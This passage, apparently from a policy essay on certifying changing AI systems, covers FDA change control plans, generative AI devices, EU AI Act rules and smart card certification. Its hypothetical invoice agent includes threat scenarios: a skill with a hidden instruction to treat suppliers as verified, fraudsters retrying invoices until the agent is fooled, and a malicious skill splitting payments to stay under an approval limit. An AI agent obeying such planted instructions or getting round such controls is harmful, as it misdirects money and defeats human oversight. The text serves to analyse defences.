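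The IMDRF's structure is almost the same as the FDA's. It calls the three parts the description of changes, the change plan and the impact assessment. The change plan covers performance evaluation and update procedures. It has no separate component for retraining because much medical software has no model to retrain. The IMDRF asks for pass marks that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The wrist software's bound of 0.88 is quantitative and can be statistically sound, but the company would also have to explain why missing up to 12% of fractures is acceptable when a radiologist also reads every image.

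The FDA expects to review nearly every revision of a plan, whereas the IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor revisions without a new authorisation. That would make it easier to correct a reference or clarify a procedure, but somebody would have to decide which revisions were minor. The IMDRF also warns that some countries may not allow local updates. It puts more emphasis than the FDA on monitoring the combined effect of changes after release, when the manufacturer can compare the predictions in its impact assessment with what has happened.

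It also suggests that companies worried about a plan delaying their launch could submit the device for review without one, then submit a plan with their first change. By then they will know more about how the device performs in hospitals and which changes it needs, so the plan may be better.

Even with common principles, a plan written for one country may not work in another, because countries disagree about which changes need permission. If the wrist company also sold its software in a country that did not accept plans, it might have to wait for a separate review there before releasing the model that found 460 fractures, even though it could release that model immediately in the United States. Until then, it would have to support two versions, and a radiologist who worked in both countries could get different flags for the same X-ray.

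## What authorised change plans have covered, and the difficulty with generative AI

Few makers of AI-enabled devices have obtained a change control plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found a plan for about one device in twenty, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

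Other counts cover different periods and specialties. Carvalho and colleagues (2025) give figures for all AI devices up to the end of 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers only 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviews radiology devices in FDA databases through April 2026.

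| Source | AI-enabled devices examined | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 794, authorised 2023–2025 | 43 (5.4%) |
| Carvalho and colleagues | 1,016, authorised by the end of 2024 | 15 (1.5%) |
| Study of 2024 authorisations | 168, authorised in 2024 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Radiology review | 870 radiology devices, listed through April 2026 | 34 (3.9%) |

These counts cannot all be right unless the studies defined AI-enabled devices differently. If 28 devices received plans in 2024, the total by the end of that year cannot have been 15. The study of 2024 also puts 15 of its 28 plans in radiology, but the radiology review found 34 plans in all, 22 of them from 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the reason. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the agency's database did not match the device's public summary, and the review had to resolve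 the discrepancy by hand.

The growth in authorised plans is clearer than their exact number. Carvalho and colleagues report 53 plans for all devices, with or without AI, at the end of 2024, and the radiology review reports 170 by April 2026. Radiology had the most AI plans in 2024, followed by neurology with four and anaesthesiology with three. This ranking mostly reflects how AI devices are distributed across specialties, since radiology accounts for 77.5% of all AI submissions to the FDA.

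Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a "missed opportunity" and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified. They may be right, but the denominator of the 5.4% figure includes manufacturers with nothing to gain from a plan because they expected to make no significant changes. A better denominator would be the devices whose makers later filed a new application for a change that a plan could have covered.

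### What the plans list and what hospitals can read

Most of the changes in the radiology plans involve retraining on new data, wider compatibility or optimising the algorithm. Hospitals often cannot learn much more than that. Dabek and colleagues searched the public information about each plan for four elements and found a list of changes for 90% of plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%.

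Of the plans that described how users would hear about changes, 70% used the labelling or instructions for use, and only 30% used direct written messages to customers. Some used more than one method. A radiologist who read the instructions when the hospital bought the software may never open them again, so a note there is a weak way to announce a change in how the software behaves.

The radiology review scored each device's public documents out of eight, and the scores ranged from zero to eight with a mean of five. No summary described continuous performance monitoring or named a *drift trigger*, a fall in performance that would lead the manufacturer to retrain the model. Manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the public summary, so the plans themselves may contain both, but a hospital has no way to tell.

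### An update made under a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised the device and its change plan together through the De Novo route. The plan's two parts have older names. The *pre-specifications* define the permitted changes, and the *algorithm change protocol* sets out how to develop and test them.

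The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also had to use each patient's data for either training or testing, but not both, since a model may do better on patients whose data it was trained on. They also compared the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was not inferior in any of them.

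The fixed overall targets set a minimum that later updates cannot lower. Subgroup results are compared with the previous version, not the original, so they could decline gradually over several updates. A comparison with the original device is meant to catch such a decline.

Fibresolve is evidence that a manufacturer can carry out a planned update, but neither it nor the counts show that plans make updates faster or safer. A plan removes an FDA review, so it ought to save time. How much depends on how long the manufacturer's own testing takes and how often it uses the plan. Outsiders cannot easily find this out, because manufacturers document these updates in their own files. A useful study would compare similar devices with and without plans, measuring the time from a finished model to its release and the device's performance in hospitals afterwards. It would have to account for the possibility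 that manufacturers who write plans are more careful to begin with.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The invented wrist software answers one question about one kind of image, so its maker can write down a pass mark. *Generative AI*, which produces text, images or other content, accepts almost any input and can give a different answer each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not propose a policy change. It also leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

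It isn't clear whether any medical device that uses generative AI is on the market. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, describes UpDoc as a conversational model wrapped around a fixed medical protocol. The department may exclude it for that reason.

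Suppose a company wants to sell an AI assistant that texts patients after knee surgery, asks about their symptoms, and advises them to wait, phone the clinic or go to hospital. The company rents the underlying model from another firm.

### Independence and harm

The FDA would place each function of such a device on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, which has four levels according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). At the first level, the software gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. At the second, it gives information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care. At the third, it takes actions itself under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it does so alone.

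The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Advice on whether chest pain needs a hospital visit also ranks high, even though its function is informational.

The knee assistant only gives information, but its advice tells patients what to do, and a patient with a blood clot could die if it advised waiting. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to each message would not make the advice less directive. The agency would also count unnecessary trips to hospital as harm, so the company could not make the assistant look safe by having it send everyone there. Because a conversation can start with general information and become more directive, the FDA is considering tests of whole conversations.

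*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the standard practice of rating a device's risks by the probability and severity of harm. Independence is only a rough substitute for probability, because it affects how many chances people have to catch an error but not how often the software makes one. For example, a poor model whose supervisor approves everything may do more damage than a good model working alone.

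Manufacturers would also need to know what follows from a position on the grid. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not link regions of the grid to amounts of evidence or to the existing legal classes of device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because it fears that companies will otherwise design around the borders between categories. It also objects to treating functions for patients as riskier merely because patients use them. The FDA is considering this because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. That reason seems sound for the knee assistant, since no clinician reads its advice before the patient does.

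### An examination modelled on doctors' training

No test can cover every conversation a patient might start. The FDA therefore suggests evaluating a generative device somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, who qualify without facing every possible case. The first stage is *benchmarking*, a set of tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a manufacturer would choose the ones that suit its device. The ten include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, admitting uncertainty, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question.

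The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, has five options of increasing rigour. The company could run the assistant on past patients' messages, or let it answer live messages without sending the answers to anyone. The company could also use actors as patients or have clinicians judge real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which the FDA does not expect to require for every device.

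Both stages would test the finished product as patients will use it, rather than the foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath) alone. The company's instructions and safeguards can change what the model does, so the same model might pass in one product and fail in another.

Examinations are useful for judging doctors partly because people who can answer hard medical questions usually also notice when a patient has stopped making sense. A model's abilities may not go together in the same way, which limits the comparison. The Chamber of Commerce similarly asks the FDA to test defined tasks and avoid broad claims of "competency". Lenz raises a difficulty that comes earlier: the FDA does not discuss how a manufacturer should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary. The company behind the knee assistant would have to decide which of many differently worded answers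 to a message about swelling are acceptable before it could set a pass mark.

### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The most contested question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. Monitoring could consist of rerunning the benchmarks and comparing the results with thresholds set in advance, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance.

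Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange. A study before sale examines one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest in the idea, but its argument is good for a product that will keep changing. However, monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached patients, and rare failures take many conversations to find. If the knee assistant gave dangerous reassurance in one conversation in 1,000, a clinician who read 500 random conversations would have about a 61% chance of seeing no example (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require reading about 3,000. The exchange is therefore more attractive where an error does little harm.

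Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. A current pilot programme goes further in one respect because, according to MedTech Dive, it exempts companies from the authorisation requirement while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive also reports that one participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice.

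People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but do not always do so, and that hospitals should vet the tools they use. MedTech Dive also reported that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed uniform monitoring rules in comments on an earlier FDA request. AdvaMed prefers requirements that depend on risk and build on existing quality systems.

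### When another company changes the model

Unlike the wrist software, the knee assistant can change when its maker edits the prompt, the safeguards or the way the assistant looks up information, or when the supplier of its foundation model replaces that model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the range of controls under consideration, from a note in the manufacturer's records to FDA authorisation before the change. A predetermined change control plan is one option for changes the manufacturer can anticipate.

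Suppose the supplier announces that it will retire version 4 of its model in three months and offers version 5 as a replacement. The knee company could have a plan that allows the switch only if the complete assistant passes the benchmarks it passed before sale. But that plan would give the FDA less to judge than the wrist company's plan does. The supplier chooses the training data and decides which parts of the model change, so the knee company could not complete the protocol's sections on data management and retraining. It could commit only to a test and a procedure for installing the new model. The plan's value would depend almost entirely on how well the benchmarks represented real patients.

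A supplier that changes the model without notice causes a worse problem, because the company cannot test the new version before patients use it. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. In 2024 Innolitics asked the agency whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough. Nightly tests would limit how long a large change went unnoticed, but patients could still receive bad advice for a day, and the tests might miss a small change. A contract that guaranteed notice and kept version 4 available during testing would let the company test the new version before patients used it, if the supplier agreed to the contract and honoured it.

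The agency also suggests a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*. A supplier would send the FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compares it to how a gel capsule maker can disclose its recipe to the FDA without showing it to the drug company that buys the capsules.

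The comparison works for secrecy but less well for change, because the file would help with unannounced updates only if the supplier kept its promise to announce them. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show independently that their devices are safe and effective. Suppliers also have little incentive to disclose anything, as the FDA concedes. A large model supplier may earn little from medical devices, and the knee company probably cannot force it to file.

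### Existing powers or a new law

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Stakeholders had already disagreed before the paper about whether existing law was adequate. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed considered the agency's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market. In Lenz's view, the proposals for evaluation before sale seem to fit existing processes, but the monitoring ideas may need new powers.

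Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, and that three experts support the idea. A hospital that trains its own model knows when the model changes, so the case for treating it differently is reasonable. The framework would not help the knee company, which sells a commercial product and rents its model.

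### Changes that plans have not yet handled

The best-documented plans are for software with a defined task, where the manufacturer makes the changes itself and can test them before release. We can learn little from them about software that keeps learning while in use. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, noted that the FDA had approved no continuously learning device as of November 2024. If the health department is right that no generative device has authorisation, no plan has yet covered replacing a rented foundation model inside one.

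Agents that use outside tools are even less like the devices that authorised change plans have covered. One of the ten benchmark elements would test whether a device plans safely, recognises errors in its tools and stops for human approval before an irreversible action. This test would cover only the tools the device has when it is tested. The FDA asks whether using external tools calls for additional oversight, but proposes no separate rules for it.

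## A change plan for an agent's tools: what it could and could not cover

The FDA proposes no separate rules for external tools, but a company could try to write a change control plan for an agent's toolset. A plan for the invoice agent would list the tool changes the company expects and a test for each. An outside examiner would approve the plan together with the agent on 1 March, and the company could then make any listed change that passed its test without seeking new approval.

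The argument that this would work has four premises:

1. The company can foresee changes by type, even if it cannot foresee each change.
2. A test fixed in advance can tell good changes from bad ones.
3. The agent's intended use stays the same.
4. The company that holds the approval controls when a change takes effect.

If all four premises are true, an examiner can sensibly judge changes that nobody has made yet. The premises are roughly true of the wrist software, whose maker decides when to retrain it and can count the fractures it finds. For the invoice agent, each premise is true of only some changes.

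### Testing the premises on the invoice agent

Many changes to an agent's tools are easy to foresee. Suppliers fix bugs, the bank revises its interface, and invoices arrive in new formats. New skills are harder to foresee. A skill can teach the agent any task that someone can describe, so "a new skill" is hardly a type of change. The company could list something narrower, such as skills that convert foreign invoices into the ledger's format and contain no code. The skill of 11 March might fit that entry, but somebody would have to read it to find out, because a skill with the right title can also contain an instruction to treat certain suppliers as already verified.

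A fixed test works best when the right answer is known. The company can run a new version of the PDF tool on old invoices and compare the account numbers it extracts with the correct ones. The company can't do this for a skill that lets the agent negotiate later payment dates by e-mail. It would first have to decide what counts as a good negotiation, and it had no reason to do so on 1 March if it did not expect the skill.

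The wrist software stays within its intended use partly because it cannot do much else. The model inside the invoice agent could do many other jobs if it had the tools and somebody asked. If the agent gained a skill for comparing suppliers, a manager might ask it which freelancers the company should stop hiring. The agent would then be helping to decide who gets work, although nobody had declared a new purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), raises the same problem for EU law. An agent connected to an organisation's systems may contribute to high-risk purposes for which nobody deployed it, while the rule on changes of purpose fits cases where somebody chose the new purpose. Restricting the agent's permissions would probably keep its use steadier than writing the intended use into a plan.

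The premise about control fails for every tool that somebody else runs. The PDF vendor updates its service whenever it likes, and a test the next day comes too late for invoices processed overnight. The company could run a fixed copy on its own machines, or pay for a contract that guarantees notice of updates. The agent's ability to install skills is easier to deal with. The company can switch it off, or have the harness hold each skill until it passes an *admission check*, a test that a new tool or skill must pass before the agent may use it.

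### Three groups of changes

The premises sort the agent's possible changes as follows.

| Change to the invoice agent | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patched version of a PDF tool that the company runs itself | Covered by a plan | Same function and permissions, known right answers, and the company decides when to switch |
| Another read-only source of exchange rates | Covered by a plan that describes it narrowly | The company can compare its answers with published rates |
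| First tool that can move money | Fresh evaluation | Nobody has tested how the agent behaves when it can make irreversible payments |
| New model | Fresh evaluation | All the earlier tests of the agent's behaviour used the old model |
| Skill of an unforeseen kind that the agent picks itself | Outside any plan | No listed type, no test and no decision by the company |
| Unannounced update to an outside PDF service | Outside any plan | The agent uses it before anyone can test it |

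A plan can therefore cover an update to PDF software if the company installs it, but not if a vendor installs the same update overnight. The invoice agent already had a payment tool on 1 March. If the company had approved the agent with only the other seven tools and connected the bank later, the old tests would have covered an agent whose mistakes an accountant could correct before any money left.

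A plan could arguably cover a new model too, provided the agent repeats every test it passed on 1 March. The FDA is considering plans of this kind for generative devices. This is a reasonable way to save paperwork, but it amounts to a fresh evaluation without the outside examiner. The company can do without the examiner only if the tests are good enough, and a new model is the change most likely to fail in ways the old tests were not designed to catch.

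A change plan cannot approve an unforeseen skill in advance, because nobody yet knows what the skill is. If the harness holds the skill back, somebody can read it, decide what it should do and request an evaluation, so it may be approved later. The plan should also require a full evaluation after a set number of listed changes, because minor changes can add up to a major one, as recognised in the Common Criteria rules.

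### An acceptance test with 299 invoices

The plan needs a pass mark for the patched PDF tool. The company could run the whole agent with the new version on 299 past invoices, in a copy of the system that makes no real payments. A run fails if the agent tries to pay the wrong account or the wrong amount. The new version passes only if no run fails.

The number comes from the same formula as the tests for a substituted model, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 299 independent runs, the chance of seeing no failure is:

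0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

An agent that failed on 1% of invoices or more would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, so 299 clean runs support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This is the smallest number of runs that works, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass 298 runs just over 5% of the time.

The 95% figure describes how often the test would reject a bad version, not the probability that the agent is good enough. If a vendor released twenty versions in a year that each failed on 1% of invoices, about one would pass.

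Good versions would also often fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. The company could allow one failure, but would then need 473 runs for the same confidence. It has to choose between the two rules beforehand, because if it starts with 299 runs and adds more only when it sees a failure, a bad version gets two chances to pass.

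Whether 1% is low enough is a separate matter. The company processes 1,000 invoices a month.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.1 |

Most companies would not accept ten misdirected payments a month. Running 2,995 test invoices is feasible if software can check the results, but 29,956 is more than two years' worth of invoices. For very rare failures, the company has to rely on something other than counting failures in tests, such as a payment limit that the model cannot change.

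### When the runs do not resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of those the agent will process. Suppose the company takes all 299 from its regular domestic suppliers, whose invoices are easiest to check. Foreign suppliers send 5% of the company's invoices, and the patched tool misreads 40% of those because it confuses decimal commas with thousands separators. The overall failure rate is 2%, or about 20 invoices a month, but a test using only domestic invoices finds none of these errors.

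A random sample of 299 would include about 15 foreign invoices, and the tool would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through the test without a failure (0.98²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.002). The result therefore depends on which invoices are tested as well as how many. Even a random sample of last year's invoices stops being representative if the company starts buying from a new country.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeated runs because a model may respond differently to the same task. Running 30 invoices ten times each would reveal that variation, but the company would still have tested the agent on only 30 layouts. The paper therefore also recommends recording which situations the tests covered, including tool failures, conflicting instructions, outdated data and instructions hidden in outside documents.

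Covering more situations with the same number of runs weakens the evidence about each. If the company divides its runs equally among ten kinds of situation, it has about 30 for each, and 30 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. The company could use more of its runs on the most dangerous situations, but it would then have to reweight the results for the overall figure to describe ordinary use.

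The calculation fails against an adversary, because a fraudster does not send random invoices and can keep trying until one works. If each new attempt has a 1% chance of fooling the agent, the same arithmetic that reassured the company gives the fraudster a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 independent attempts. The fraudster can then reuse the layout that worked, so a failure that would occur once in a million random invoices might occur on every invoice the fraudster sends.

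Testing with hostile invoices is still worthwhile because it finds weaknesses that the company can fix. But if the testers find none, the result shows only that those testers failed on those days, and nobody can use it to estimate how often the tool would fail against attackers who try something else. A plan for a tool that reads strangers' documents therefore needs both a pass mark and limits on what the agent can do when the tool is wrong.

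### What would void the approval

A plan specifies which changes need no new approval. The examiner also needs a rule for when the old approval ends, and two recent proposals give different ones.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The invoice agent would be at about the fourth level if employees step in only to approve large payments. To get a certificate, the developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an argument, with evidence, that the agent never exceeds the claimed level. The third party then runs its own tests.

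The certificate covers one set of technical specifications, including the model, prompts and tools, in one operating environment. A change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate it. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates more situations in which the agent might need the user's approval. The developer then has to repeat the certification procedure, though the third party may speed it up for minor updates.

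They do not define "minor", so the third party has to make the hardest decision. The certificate also covers only how far the agent acts without its user. If a PDF tool starts reading account numbers from hidden text, the agent could ask for approval as often as before and still send money to the wrong place.

Hsu and colleagues propose a more detailed document for banks, the Agent Reliability Profile. It is a signed record of the claim that one deployed agent works reliably for a specified level of autonomy, setting, set of action types and set of controls. The evidence can range from the bank's own documents to tests by an independent assessor. Each Profile has an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that void it or require partial retesting. Changes that ordinarily void it include moving the agent to a new setting, removing a critical control, adding a more consequential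 kind of action, and changing the model or harness in a way that can alter tested behaviour.

New tools warrant different treatment depending on the kinds of action they allow. Hsu and colleagues distinguish twelve kinds, graded by how reversible and consequential they are. Reading and calculating have no side effects, moving funds is irreversible, and creating other agents extends what the agent can do. An exchange-rate tool would add no new kind of action to the invoice agent, but a first payment tool would. Judging tools this way is better than treating them all alike, but it underrates tools that only read. The agent pays whatever account number the PDF tool supplies, even though that tool moves no money itself.

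Hsu and colleagues also identify a change that no manifest would record. Suppose an employee must approve each payment but, after a month of correct proposals from the agent, starts clicking "approve" without looking. Hsu and colleagues would classify this agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest, because the approval no longer controls anything. To detect this, they suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often the employee rejects a payment. A company can also occasionally insert a deliberately wrong proposal to see whether the employee notices, and block it before any money moves.

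Someone also has to bear the burden of proof when the effect of a change is unclear. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how aviation handles this under DO-330, a standard for the software tools used to build and check aircraft software. If a tool stays the same but its operating environment changes, its qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis determines which parts of the qualification the applicant must renew.

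The same default would suit agents. The company may be unable to trace which earlier results a new skill affects, and if approval lasted until someone proved harm, most harmful skills would probably be out of use before it was withdrawn. However, the agent would stop for many harmless changes, so the company would have a strong reason to write a good plan for the common ones.

### AIUC-1 and retesting by the calendar

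At least one certification scheme for agents already operates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the AIUC-1 standard, which covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. According to the auditing firm Sensiba, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified. Sensiba sells these audits, so its description of the work is more useful than its praise for the scheme.

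Certification typically takes four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a company that sells a customer service agent. The certificate is valid for twelve months, but the holder has to repeat the technical testing at least every three months to keep it. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. By contrast, Common Criteria certificates stay on the list for five years with no compulsory retest.

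Testing on a calendar is simple to enforce and catches changes that nobody reported, including changes to a rented model. But if the auditor tested the invoice agent on 1 March, the next compulsory test could be as late as 1 June. By then the agent would have used the 11 March skill for more than eleven weeks and processed nearly 3,000 invoices. A scheme for agents with open toolsets therefore needs both a calendar and a rule triggered by changes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly lists tool availability among the things that can change an agent's behaviour and calls static risk assessments insufficient in its introduction to AIUC-1.

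AIUC itself has asked for assurance about specific deployments. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, it recommends that institutions reach a documented conclusion about each important use of AI, "subject to appropriate refresh". That wording allows retesting after a change, but an institution would still have to decide which changes warrant it.

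### Changes determined in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, includes something like a change plan. Under Article 43(4), the provider of a *high-risk* system must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale. A change to such a system does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and recorded it in the technical documentation.

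An agent that only processes invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that helps a manager decide which freelancers to drop may well be, because employment is one of the areas the Act lists.

It's unclear whether an agent that installs a skill "continues to learn". The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, and a skill changes how the agent works even though nobody retrains the model. Even if the agent does count as learning, the exception would cover the skill of 11 March only if the provider had determined and assessed that kind of change beforehand.

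Planned changes to systems that do not learn may also avoid being classed as substantial modifications. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CERRE considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system. It concludes that this may or may not be a substantial modification, depending on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update or the exception for learning applies. CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment, and a broad one saves them work later.

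This matters more than it would at the FDA, where agency staff review the plan. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including employment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A provider could therefore write, assess and approve its own generous list of future changes. Market surveillance authorities can step in later, but nobody independent has to read the list before the changes begin.

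Even a careful list can miss effects outside the system. In an invented example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to raise the alarm when a patient deteriorates on the ward. The alarm system sets its thresholds using the first system's risk score. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, yet the alarm system may perform worse because its vendor validated it with the old scores.

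Under the amended text of Article 25 on EUR-Lex, a company that supplies tools or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use this duty to demand that the PDF vendor give notice of updates. The duty does not extend to people who publish free and open-source tools, so it would not cover many of the skills in a public registry.

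None of these high-risk rules applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It rewrote paragraph 3 of Article 43 but did not change paragraph 4. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It also reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has appeared. In June the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, so providers do not yet know how it will treat an added tool.

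### Certifying the process instead of the version

All these arrangements start from an examined version and limit how far it may change. Patel asks whether this still makes sense for software whose developer releases a new version every day, and suggests two alternatives. An authority could certify the process that produces the versions and test a sample of them, or certify a small core that seldom changes and accept changes to everything around it. Patel thinks each would give up part of what a certificate now means, and that no scheme has a workable form of either.

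A version certificate shows that a laboratory tested the build the customer is using. Certifying the developer's process instead gives up that claim and shows only that the developer reviews and tests its builds in an approved way, so the current build could still be faulty. Process certificates already exist for organisations. Hsu and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as the closest existing scheme to certification, and note that it does not cover how any particular agent behaves.

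Spot checks recover only a little of the lost assurance. If the PDF vendor releases 50 versions in a year, two of them are bad and a laboratory tests five at random, there is about an 81% chance that it tests neither of the bad ones. A check may also come after customers have used the version for weeks. Random checks do discourage a vendor from cutting corners on every release, but they are a poor way to find a single release that misreads account numbers.

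A process certificate makes most sense when one organisation produces many similar versions and keeps records of how it tested them. This describes the PDF vendor and perhaps the model's supplier, but not a public registry, where thousands of unconnected people write skills in their own ways. The company could still have its own admission process certified, so that a buyer or auditor knew that somebody had read and tested each skill before the agent used it. That assurance would depend on the company following the process even when it urgently needed a skill that was still waiting for review, such as one that could read an overdue invoice.

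Certifying a stable core still allows a claim about the product, but a much smaller one. Hsu and colleagues propose this for the platforms on which banks build agents. They cite the platform at the payments company Stripe, which offers over a thousand tools and skills through one shared service and lets teams build or change their own agents at any time. A Profile for such a platform would state only what no agent on it can do. For example, kinds of action outside a stated set must be unavailable in the software, not just forbidden by policy. The platform would also need a closed registry of tools with standards for admission. A single counterexample would disprove the claim and void the Profile of every agent that relies on it.

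For the invoice agent, the core could be the harness with its rule that a named employee approves every payment above €5,000. If no tool or skill can alter that rule, the certified claim stays true however many skills are added, and nobody has to foresee what they are. But a malicious skill could still have the agent send a fraudster twenty payments of €4,900 each without making the claim false.

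## Smart cards certified to accept software nobody has evaluated

Since 2010, smart card makers have had a procedure for certifying a card's stable core. It lets a SIM card or bank card keep its Common Criteria certificate while accepting applications that did not exist when the laboratory tested the card. This is the closest precedent for an agent with an open toolset.

A smart card is a small computer that can run several applications. Oracle's *Java Card System* (2024), a protection profile for cards that run small Java programs, lists typical uses that include payment, transport tickets, mobile subscriptions, identity documents, health records and loyalty points. Issuers wanted to add such applications to cards that customers already had. A SIM card can stay in a phone for years, and posting a new one to every customer whenever a bank or bus company joined would be slow and expensive.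 French mobile operators took an early interest. The *(U)SIM Java Card Platform Protection Profile* (2010), which the operator SFR wrote with the firm Trusted Labs and the operators' trade association, has "Evolutive Certification Scheme" in its subtitle.

Under the ordinary rules, adding an application would have taken the card out of its evaluated configuration, so an issuer could not have extended a card and kept it certified.

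### From a French trial note to the EU scheme

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, wrote a procedure for trial use in December 2010 and translated it into English as *Certification of "open" smart card products* (2012). Agencies from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom then issued an almost identical version for Europe as the Joint Interpretation Library's *Certification of "open" smart card products* (2013).

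The European text was also labelled "for trial use", but it has lasted. ENISA's *Certification of “open” smart card products* (2024) lists the current version as 1.1, the same number as the 2013 edition. In its December 2025 regulation, the European Commission kept that version among the documents that apply to smart cards at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. Certification bodies still use the approach. ANSSI's *Java Card MultiApp V4.2 platform in open configuration on IC IFX_CCI_000010h* (2026), a certification report from June, covers a card of this type.

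### Open platforms and unknown applications

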